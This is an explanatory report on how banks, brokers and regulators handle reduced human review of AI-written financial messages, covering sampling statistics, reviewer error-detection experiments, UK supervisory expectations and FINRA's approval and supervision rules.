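# Reduced human review of AI-generated financial communications: what regulators expect when staff check only a sample

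## How staff check AI-written messages and advice in finance

Banks, brokers, insurers and financial advisers use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers' questions, draft letters and prepare material that staff use to give advice or decide cases. They now do much of this work with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that compose a new answer to each request. The answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer about a fee or a policy term can cost a customer money. Firms therefore have some of their own staff, called reviewers, check what the AI produces.

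The obvious safeguard is to have a reviewer read every output before anyone relies on it, but growing volume is making this impractical. Firms can instead review only the doubtful outputs, review a sample, or review none as long as customers seem to do well. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee these firms, have to decide how much they will let firms reduce review. Firms remain fully responsible even when they review less. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects firms to remain responsible for the services they provide even when another company owns the model.

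### One question about a loan, checked four ways

In a hypothetical case, a customer with three years left on a personal loan uses the chat in her bank's app to ask whether she can pay the loan off early without a charge. The AI drafts a reply saying she can, but her contract includes a £180 charge for early repayment.

Under prior approval, a reviewer opens the draft before the customer sees it, compares it with the loan agreement and corrects it. The bank spends a few minutes on the mistake, and the customer only has to wait for her reply, possibly until Monday if she wrote on a Saturday night. People in the industry use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person must act on the output before it takes effect.

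Review by exception puts a filter between the model and the customer. The filter may be a list of rules (hold any reply that mentions a bereavement, or a sum above £10,000) or a second AI system that scores each draft. Drafts that the filter flags go to a reviewer, and the rest are sent straight to the customer. If the bank decided in advance to hold every reply about early repayment, a reviewer can catch a wrong answer on that subject before it is sent. Otherwise the customer receives it within seconds, and nobody at the bank has read it or has any reason to. A bank can also run the filter after sending, but then a flag can only start a correction.

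With sampling, no one reads a reply before it goes out. Some days later a reviewer reads a selected share of the week's conversations, which may not include this one. A small sample can easily miss a rare error altogether. If the reviewer does find the error, the bank can write to the customer, but how much the letter helps depends on what she has done since. If she has already repaid, the bank can refund the £180, but she may have emptied a savings account because of the answer. The bank can also look for the same mistake in other conversations, where it probably appears too. Mills counts manual sampling among the methods that firms relied on before AI.

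In outcome monitoring, the bank tracks complaints, refunds, disputed charges and customer losses instead of reading the messages. It discovers the mistaken reply only after enough borrowers have complained about an unexpected charge, which may take months. By then, it can do little more than compensate them and fix the system for future customers. The method also detects some errors better than others. If the AI had wrongly told the customer that there *was* a charge, she might have kept the loan and paid avoidable interest without knowing she had reason to complain. To find that error, the bank would have to think of comparing how many customers repay after asking.

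Mills expects firms to mix these arrangements, with more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse and stronger controls where the result matters more to the customer. He also mentions a variant in which a person supervises the work while it runs and can step in. The loan question suggests that some tasks will be hard to sort, because it looks routine but the repayment that follows from it is hard to undo.

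### When a member of staff stands in between

The chat reply is a client communication, meaning any message that a firm sends or shows to a customer. Decision support is AI output that a member of staff uses to advise a client or decide a case. Suppose the customer telephones instead, and the employee who takes the call asks an AI tool to summarise the customer's loan agreement. The summary leaves out the charge, so the employee tells the customer there is none, which is the same wrong answer the chat reply gave.

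Mills gives examples from current and likely practice. An adviser uses AI to summarise a fact-find (the record of a client's finances and aims) or to draft a suitability letter (which explains why a recommendation fits the client). Call-centre staff see suggested replies while talking to a customer. In small-business lending, AI recommends the decision and underwriters guide the unusual cases. The two categories sometimes overlap. For example, a suitability letter begins as help for the adviser and becomes a client communication when the adviser sends it.

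In decision support, a trained person always comes between the AI and the client, but that person may add less protection than expected. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Summaries make the problem worse because readers can't see what has been left out. The employee on the telephone could have found the missing charge only by reading the agreement, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

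Decision support is also harder to check afterwards. A reviewer can compare a chat reply with the contract, but to check an underwriter's decision they need the AI's recommendation, the file behind it and some record of the underwriter's reasoning. Where the underwriter agreed with the AI, the file may not show whether they did so from judgement or habit. Having somebody "in the loop" will not be enough, and Mills says firms should specify that person's role, what they see, when they can intervene and how to record a disagreement.

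### Why firms are reading less

The volume of messages is a big part of why staff check only a sample. If a bank's chatbot sends 50,000 replies a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each, reading them all would take more than 830 hours, the full working day of nearly 120 people. Reading one in fifty would take two or three people.

Costs also encourage firms to review less. The price of running a model as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in roughly two years, according to Stanford University figures that Mills cites. The wages of people who can interpret a loan agreement have not fallen similarly, so human review becomes the expensive part of each answer. However, Mills also observes that firms' total spending on AI appears to be rising, partly because regulated businesses have to pay for monitoring, so the overall saving is less clear.

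Then there is speed, which is much of what firms are buying. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists faster and more responsive service among the benefits to consumers, and a live conversation cannot survive a reviewer's queue. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, sees the risk in the same quality. In an interview with Reuters, which The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) carried, Rusu named the ability to do things "at pace" as the main reason that AI agents bring new risks. (An AI agent takes steps and uses tools to reach a goal, instead of only producing text.)

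Older chatbots worked from scripts, so a compliance officer could approve every possible answer once. A language model may give the next customer a differently worded answer, or a different answer altogether, so approving one reply gives little assurance about the next. Performance can also shift after launch as products and customers' behaviour change, which engineers call model drift.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that the volume and speed of AI-written code make traditional manual review increasingly ineffective. AI-written financial messages are probably harder to check than code. Programmers can run automatic tests on much of their code, but it is harder to write a test that shows a bank whether a paragraph about early repayment will mislead readers.

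### How far firms have gone

The same Cambridge researchers surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level. Customer support was the most common client-facing use, and 74% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage, including 82% of young technology-based firms ("fintechs") and 67% of traditional institutions. More firms were still piloting or developing AI for customer support (46%) than had fully deployed it (27%).

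AI uses closer to a decision were less common. In credit risk and underwriting, 54% of firms had at least a pilot, while only about a third did in professional financial advice.

These figures are probably somewhat high for the industry as a whole. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own progress, those most enthusiastic about AI were more likely to reply, and more than a third had 50 employees or fewer. A figure for customer support also doesn't show how many replies a person reads before they are sent.

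The Bank of England ran *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the results. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time. Sixteen per cent used agents for automated customer communications, and no more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

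Findings from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seem to contradict this. In June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. The Alliance probably used a looser definition of "autonomy" than the UK survey did. In the UK survey, 46% of firms had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and a looser definition would count all of those as autonomous.

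In most current deployments, staff still closely oversee the output, and Mills, whose review took in 140 written submissions, came to the same view. Much of the argument about reduced review is therefore about a change that firms and supervisors expect but have not yet seen. They have reason to expect it, since 16% of UK firms use agents for customer communications and 34% either use them or plan to. Half the vendors in the Cambridge survey already sell products that can act without a person's approval, although buyers may allow less autonomy than the products offer. In the UK survey, 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, the check that remains once staff stop reading the output.

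### Who supervises, and what they can demand

The answer about the loan matters to two kinds of supervisor. A conduct supervisor checks whether the firm treated the customer properly, and a prudential supervisor checks whether the firm can absorb its losses and keep running. In the UK, the FCA supervises conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises financial soundness. Banks and insurers answer to both, while most advisers and brokers answer only to the FCA. Other countries divide the work differently. For example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore does both jobs.

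The FCA's main tools predate the current wave of AI. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of the business. Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply both to AI agents. In the loan case, the FCA could ask the bank what its system told customers, how the bank tested it and which executive was responsible. It can fine a firm, restrict its business and require it to compensate customers.

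The PRA treats the same chatbot as a model that might fail. It expects banks to keep a list of the models they use, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor their performance. It can require a bank with weak controls to hold more capital. Mills thinks AI will make these routines harder to carry out, because some models change continuously and many contain parts that the bank did not build and cannot inspect. The PRA also applies the Senior Managers Regime to the firms it oversees.

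The PRA, which supervises the bank's soundness, would not be concerned about one wrong answer worth £180, but the same answer given to 200,000 borrowers would leave a bill of £36 million, and the PRA would want to know how nobody noticed. The Bank of England also looks at risks across firms. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described simulations of "herding", in which many firms' systems behave alike at once. Herding is more plausible when firms share suppliers, and 76% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

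Regulators and firms do not yet agree on who should be responsible when an AI system goes wrong. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, which was their most common answer. Only 18% of firms gave that answer. The largest group of firms, 35%, preferred to decide case by case.

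## What occasional checks can catch

A reviewer who checks a sample of a chatbot's answers is more likely to find a mistake if they read more answers, if the chatbot is wrong more often, and if they are better at recognising wrong answers. This last factor is the hardest to measure, and most of the evidence on it comes from outside finance.

### A chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot gives customers 100,000 answers a month. One in every 1,000 is wrong, so customers get 100 wrong answers. A reviewer reads 500 answers picked at random, which takes a little over eight hours at a minute each.

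Those 500 answers contain half an error on average, so many months' samples contain none. Each answer has a 0.999 chance of being right, so the chance that all 500 are right is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 0.61. The reviewer therefore has a 39% chance of reading at least one wrong answer.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error they read, which is generous. The reply about early repayment in the loan example looks perfectly good to anyone who hasn't opened the customer's contract. Let p be the error rate, s the share of errors that the reviewer notices and n the number of answers in the sample. Any one answer is both wrong and noticed with probability ps, so the chance of finding at least one error is

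1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, n = 500 and s = 1, this gives the same 39%. If the reviewer notices only six errors in ten (s = 0.6), the probability falls to 26%. The reviewer would then report no errors in roughly three months out of four, even though 100 wrong answers went out every month.

When errors are rare, the result depends almost entirely on n × p × s, the number of errors the reviewer can expect to find. Doubling the share of errors the reviewer notices therefore helps a bank about as much as doubling the number of answers the reviewer reads.

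To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer who misses nothing must read about 3,000 answers, which takes 50 hours. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors (s = 0.6) must read about 5,000. The bank could spread the 3,000 over six months by reading 500 a month, but 600 wrong answers would have gone out by then. Combining the months also works only if the chatbot stays the same. If the bank switches to a new model or changes its fees in April, the answers from January to March can't be counted toward a sample of the new system.

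The error rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption and may be too low. Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. A bank's chatbot that answers routine questions from the bank's own documents should do much better, but the bank has to measure how much better.

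### What a clean sample leaves open

If the reviewer reads 500 answers and finds no errors, the bank still can't be sure that the chatbot is nearly perfect, because a much worse one could easily have produced the same clean sample.

The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the rate at which a sample of n answers would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. It is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large samples this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of 500 answers contains no errors, the bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 0.6%. At that rate the chatbot would send 600 wrong answers a month, six times as many as in the example.

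The 0.6% limit also holds only if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses some, the bank has to divide 0.6% by s, the share of errors the reviewer notices, as in the last column of this table. The two middle columns keep the true error rate at one in 1,000.

| Share of errors noticed (s) | Chance that 500 answers reveal an error | Answers needed for a 95% chance | Error rate that a clean sample of 500 cannot rule out |
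|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | about 3,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 33% | about 3,750 | 0.75% |
| 0.6 | 26% | about 5,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 14% | about 10,000 | 2.0% |

Finding one error in a sample of 500 answers still leaves the true error rate quite uncertain. The estimated rate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. At 100,000 answers a month, that is about 5 to 1,100 wrong answers.

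Sampling works far better when errors are common. If 2% of answers were wrong, a careful reviewer would almost certainly find some in a sample of 500, and about ten on average. If the reviewer found ten, the bank could estimate that the true rate was between roughly 1% and 3.7%, which is precise enough to decide whether to switch the chatbot off. A bank can therefore use a monthly sample of 500 to detect that its chatbot has become seriously unreliable, but not to confirm that it is wrong only once in 1,000 answers.

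### Looking where the errors are

So far the errors have been spread evenly, but a chatbot's mistakes probably often share a cause. For instance, it may be using an old list of charges or misreading a clause that appears in thousands of contracts. If all 100 errors fall among the 2,000 monthly answers about early repayment, the chatbot is wrong on 5% of those answers and right on all the others.

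A random sample does no better than before. Only about ten of its 500 answers will concern early repayment, and the chance that those ten include at least one error is about 40%. If the reviewer instead draws 60 answers from the early-repayment group alone, which takes an hour to read, the chance rises to about 95%. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors (s = 0.6), the chance of catching at least one is 84%, and it takes about 100 answers to bring it back to 95%.

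Checking a single group takes fewer readings than a random sample only if the bank already knows which group to check. If its 100,000 answers divide into 50 subjects of 2,000 each and it has no idea where the errors are, reading 60 from every subject takes 3,000 readings, the same number as a random sample needs. With 500 readings a month, the bank can check eight subjects this thoroughly. Sensible choices are products whose terms have just changed, subjects that customers complain about, and questions where a wrong answer is expensive or hard to undo.

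Nobody then reads answers on the other 42 subjects. The bank also learns little about the chatbot as a whole from the eight subjects, because it chose them for being risky. To estimate an overall error rate, it also needs to read a random sample. It might read 240 answers on four risky subjects and another 260 chosen at random. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has only a 23% chance of finding an error in the random sample, but only that sample can reveal a problem no one at the bank had thought of.

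Customers ask about several things at once and don't use the bank's names for its products, so a program has to sort the conversations by subject before anyone can sample them. If the program files a question about early repayment under "moving house", the targeted check will miss it. In a memorandum on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' guidance, lawyers warn US brokers and advisers that narrow sampling may work poorly for language models because their answers vary so much.

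### The answers nobody read

An error found in a sample is more useful if other errors resemble it. If the reviewer finds one wrong answer about early repayment, the bank can pull up all 2,000 answers on the subject, write to the 100 customers who got wrong answers and replace the faulty list of charges. If the month's 100 errors were unrelated, the same discovery would help one customer, and the other 99 would still believe what the chatbot told them. Sampling lets a bank estimate an error rate and notice patterns, but it helps a customer whose wrong answer wasn't reviewed only if a pattern leads the bank back to her.

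Under prior approval, a reviewer who reads all 100,000 answers before they go out and notices six errors in ten stops 60 wrong answers a month. An equally good reviewer checking the sample of 500 finds about one error every three months, after the customer has read it. But reading everything takes nearly 1,700 hours a month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every case as the strongest and slowest control, one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Even if s fell to 0.3, full reading would still stop 30 errors a month. The main advantage of sampling is that it takes much less staff time, but the law doesn't permit it for every kind of message. A bank could also have a second AI system read every answer, but that system would have its own s.

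The harm from errors in unreviewed messages depends on how customers act on them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 employed South Korean adults who had workplace pension plans. Each chose an investment portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise the choice. The final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. People who revised typically made only about half of the recommended change. So customers discount AI advice but still follow a good part of it. They have less room to discount an answer about early repayment than advice about a portfolio, since they can hardly half-believe that there is no charge.

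### How many errors reviewers notice

The example's value of 0.6 for s is made up. Researchers have run many experiments on people who check AI output, but few used financial staff, and none of those discussed here used a bank's chatbot.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the lending version, they had received a small loan, seen it triple in value and decided how much to repay. The bankers' own earnings depended on how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

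About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally often. Those who chose without help favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

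The participants didn't trust the AI much, so this doesn't look like automation bias. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues report that even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its grades. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. It should worry a bank that participants discounted the biased system no more than the fair one, even after a warning.

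The experiment doesn't give a value for s, because no single recommendation was an error that a participant could have marked as wrong. The fault was a bias across many applicants, which a reviewer can't see by looking at one pair at a time. For that kind of fault, s is close to zero however careful the reviewer is, so the bank has to compare results across customers to find it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and review the cases in which staff overrode the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

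For errors contained in a single answer, the experiment closest to a reviewer's job is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports and a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the mistakes. Participants caught a wrong digit 82% of the time, and a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions about 77% of the time. When they had to apply the rules on which emissions count to spot the mistake, they caught it 31% of the time, although the rules were on the screen.

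A chatbot can make similar errors. Misquoting a fee is like getting a digit wrong, and quoting a fee from last year's price list is like getting the year wrong. Misjudging whether a charge applies to a particular customer is an error about rules. If bank reviewers caught rule errors only as often as Beck's participants did, checking a random sample of 500 answers would have a 14% chance of revealing a rule error that occurs in one answer in 1,000. For a 95% chance, the bank would need to check about 9,700 answers.

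Participants also mistook correct information for errors. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions. False alarms like this become a burden when real errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags 2% of good answers produces about ten false alarms from a sample of 500, compared with at most one real error every two months. Someone then has to check the flags, and may stop taking them seriously after a few months of false alarms.

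When Beck and colleagues also required participants to type in the right figure for each one they rejected, participants rejected fewer. A bank that makes its reviewers draft a correction for every answer they flag may therefore get fewer flags. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though the bonus was small. Participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did, so a bank's most enthusiastic users of AI may not be its best reviewers.

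Trained staff might do better than low-paid online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this. Nine of the experiments it collected found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When experts did show the bias on their own kind of task, the evidence for it was much weaker.

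Radiologists are an exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the score fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If those scores carried over to bank reviewers, s would lie between about 0.2 and 0.45. They may well not carry over, because reading a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a reviewer can look up a loan charge. Still, the study shows that expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

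The order of work seems to matter too. The radiologists saw the suggestion while forming an opinion, just as a reviewer reads the chatbot's answer before thinking about the question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested the reverse order with cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public. Participants made their own identification first, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion at a rate of only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested whether people adopt false information, but not whether they miss something the AI fails to mention.

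*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a related case for independent judgement. It proposes that a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person breaking the tie when they disagree. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation, except where people's own accuracy was no better than a coin flip. People who saw the advice were poor at telling whether it was right, and relied on it too little overall, much as the bankers did.

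A bank could use this method for its samples. The reviewer would read the customer's question, look up the contract and write down the correct answer before reading the chatbot's. This is far too slow for 100,000 answers but feasible for a few hundred. By the formula, checking 350 answers this way with s = 0.9 would find slightly more errors than reading 500 quickly with s = 0.6. Nobody has shown that blind checking would raise s that far in a bank, but slower reading could make up for a much smaller sample if it caught a large enough share of the errors.

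Careful review can work. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for medical notes, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a sample of 500 would take more than 37 hours instead of eight. The charge missing from the loan summary was an omission, and according to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot.

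All of these experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors were common in them. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists. A reviewer of the invented chatbot sees only one wrong answer every two months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a bank can't safely take its value of s from someone else's experiment.

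A bank can estimate s, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting known errors in the batches they read. Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers this way in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. If a bank planted 30 wrong answers and its reviewer caught 18, it would estimate s at 0.6, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 0.77. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because planting errors makes mistakes more common and reviewers who know about the test may pay closer attention.

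### What finance staff believe has reached clients

In September 2026 the trade press reported that 62% of financial professionals said an AI-generated error had reached a client. The figure comes from a press release by Macabacus (2026), *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client*. Macabacus sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations, so it has an interest in the finding.

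The question was broader than the headline. Respondents said whether they *believed* an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past 12 months, so an error that went no further than the respondent's own boss would count. Nobody checked the documents to see how many contained errors. The release also says that 46% thought an error had "probably" landed in a deliverable without anyone catching it, which is a guess, since they hadn't seen the error.

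The headline of Randall (2026), *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, goes further than the data allow, because the respondents were individuals and several may work at the same firm. Randall also treats the 46% as a share of the 62%, which would make it about 29% of all respondents, but the release can equally be read as 46% of all respondents. Macabacus says it surveyed its 75,000 users but doesn't say how many replied, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more inclined to answer. Its customers work largely in investment banking, private equity and corporate finance, where the typical product is a valuation model or a client pitch, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a retail bank's chatbot is wrong.

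Randall reports that 85% of respondents to the survey spent half an hour or more checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, yet only 38% were confident that no error had slipped through. Among senior staff, who often do the checking, 29% said AI had made them more confident in the work, compared with 43% of analysts and associates.

Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reported a different survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or an outside audience. This is stronger evidence than a belief, but it still relies on the executives' own accounts and leaves out errors the auditors missed.

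## FINRA's rules on which messages must be approved before sending

A qualified person must usually approve a US broker's message before it goes to many customers. The broker may send messages to one customer or a few without this approval and review a selection of them later.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) wrote these rules more than ten years ago, before brokers had language models. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that oversees its member brokerage firms. It examines those firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules.

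FINRA's rules cover securities business, so they wouldn't apply to the bank's answer about repaying a loan early. But a broker's chatbot can make a similar mistake, such as wrongly telling a customer who asks about charges that she won't pay one if she sells a fund this month.

### How many people receive the message

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, sorts a broker's written messages into three classes according to who receives them.

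| Class | Recipients | Review before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A qualified principal must approve it, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | The firm decides how much to review, according to risk |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors, such as government bodies and large pension plans | The firm decides in its written procedures |

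A retail investor is anyone who isn't an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account with the firm. A letter counts as correspondence if it goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days, and as a retail communication if it goes to more.

A registered principal is a person licensed to oversee a broker's business, and the licence has to suit the product. For example, FINRA says in its published FAQ that a principal licensed only for investment companies and variable contracts can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, a kind of fund that isn't registered as an investment company. Software can't hold these licences, so an AI reviewer can't give the approval on its own, however accurate it is.

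The main exception covers retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. FINRA's examples include a commentary on the day's markets and a factual explanation of a retirement account. Posts in interactive online forums are also exempt. The firm must still review both kinds of messages as it reviews correspondence. A firm may also use a message without approving it if another firm has filed it with FINRA, FINRA's staff found it consistent with the rules, and the firm using it makes no material changes.

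A small edit can end a message's exemption from prior approval. A notice telling employees which funds will leave their pension plan and which will replace them usually needs no prior approval. If the notice has a headline promoting the new funds, the firm generally has to file it with FINRA, and a principal must approve anything the firm files. A language model asked to make the notice more engaging could easily add such a headline.

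The same content standards apply to all three classes. Every message must be fair and balanced, and none may make a false or misleading statement or omit a fact if the omission would mislead. The chatbot's wrong answer about the fund charge therefore does not meet these standards, even if nobody at the firm had to read it.

### What a broker may leave unread

FINRA Rule 3110 (*Supervision*) covers how a firm oversees its staff and business. The firm must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, and these must suit its size, business and customers. The review must identify complaints, instructions, customers' money and securities, and any subject that other rules require the firm to review. The firm decides how much more to review based on the risk.

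A firm that doesn't review all its correspondence before sending it must train staff in its correspondence procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures. The rule therefore permits sampling but sets no minimum share, so the firm has to work out how large a sample it needs to detect problems.

A random sample probably isn't enough by itself. If a customer complains in a chat that isn't in the sample, the firm hasn't identified the complaint. To find every complaint and instruction, the firm needs software that checks all the conversations, because a chatbot produces too many for staff to read.

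In *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which introduced Rule 3110, FINRA accepted tools that search messages for listed words. A message that the tool doesn't flag can count as reviewed if the tool keeps an electronic record of checking it. This review by exception allows a firm to leave most of its correspondence unread by any person. The firm has to understand the tool's limitations and consider whether they call for further review. The principal who relies on the tool is responsible for any deficiency in its criteria that means the system is not reasonably designed.

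Word lists are poorly suited to catching a chatbot's errors. They can flag an employee's promise of "guaranteed" returns, but they can't distinguish a true "there is no charge" from a false one. A word search would pass the wrong answer about the fund and record it as reviewed, although the review had almost no chance of finding the mistake. That record might not help the firm much, since the principal is responsible for criteria that miss an obvious kind of error.

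When a person reviews a message, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date, and what it did about any significant problem. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," according to the rule. A principal can delegate some of the review to unlicensed staff but remains responsible for it. These requirements don't guarantee that the reviewer checks an answer against the fund's actual charges, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that reviewers who seem careful miss many errors.

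### A chatbot's answer and an email to 8,000 customers

In May 2024 FINRA explained that a chatbot's messages can belong to any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and that the firm must review them accordingly. FINRA added in a footnote that a firm's procedures need not require review of all correspondence before use. It also confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

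On the most natural reading of FINRA's rules, the answer about the fund charge is correspondence because the chatbot wrote it for one customer. No principal has to approve it before it is sent, and the broker can include it in a risk-based review afterwards.

Suppose the broker's marketing team has an AI system write an email recommending a bond fund to 8,000 customers. The email is a retail communication, so a principal must approve it before the team sends it, and checking a sample afterward does not meet that requirement. Prior approval is also far more practical here than for the chatbot, because one careful reading covers all 8,000 copies, while reading a chatbot answer protects only one customer.

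Language models weaken this logic by making it easy to write a different text for each recipient. The AI system could produce 8,000 versions of the email, each mentioning the customer's own holdings. These might count as 8,000 pieces of correspondence or as a single retail communication. Rule 2210 counts the recipients of a communication, but its definitions include no test for how different two texts must be to count separately. If rewording were enough, any firm could avoid prior approval by personalising its advertisements. A cautious firm would treat the versions as one retail communication, although a principal who approves the template hasn't seen the text the model adds to it.

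If 300 customers ask the chatbot about the same fund charge in a month and get nearly the same answer, far more than 25 retail investors have received it, which might make it a retail communication. It would still need no prior approval as long as it didn't recommend or promote anything. The classification matters much more when the chatbot suggests what to buy, because a suggestion that can count as correspondence when sent to one customer may need a principal's approval when sent to 300.

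FINRA also reminds firms in its guidance that an AI-made recommendation to a retail customer can fall under Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on the quality of brokers' recommendations. FINRA doesn't require prior approval of a one-to-one message simply because it contains advice, whereas Hong Kong requires a check before high-risk advice is sent.

The rules treat decision support differently again. Suppose the customer telephones and an employee answers using an AI summary that leaves out the fund charge. Rule 2210's approval requirement doesn't cover the summary, because it never reaches the public, or the answer, because it is spoken. FINRA's rules address the mistake mainly through review of the resulting sale. A principal has to review the firm's securities transactions, and here too Rule 3110 lets the firm concentrate on the riskiest. But that review is unlikely to reveal that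 the customer agreed to the sale because of a bad summary.

### What the records show about an AI message

Rule 2210 requires the firm to keep a copy of each retail communication, along with the dates of first and last use, the source of any statistics or charts, and the name of the principal who approved it. If no principal approved it, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. For correspondence, Rule 3110 requires records that let FINRA identify who prepared an outgoing message and who reviewed it. The firm must keep these records for the period set by the SEC's Rule 17a-4(b), generally at least three years.

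Both rules are written as if a person prepared the message. For the chatbot's answer, that person could be the employee who configured the system or the manager who put it into service, or there may be no one who meaningfully prepared it. In its 2024 guidance, FINRA says its record-keeping rules apply to AI-generated messages but doesn't explain whose name belongs in the record.

The records also make it hard to find the cause of an error. A saved conversation shows that the chatbot denied there was a charge. To find out why, the firm would need the instructions it gave the model, the fee document the model used, and the version of the model in use that day. FINRA's two rules don't list any of these among the records a firm must keep. Without the version, the firm can't tell whether last month's sample came from the same chatbot that customers are using now.

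### What FINRA suggests, and what it requires

FINRA recommends some of these extra records in its 2026 annual oversight report, released on 9 December 2025. A summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), notes that this was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents.

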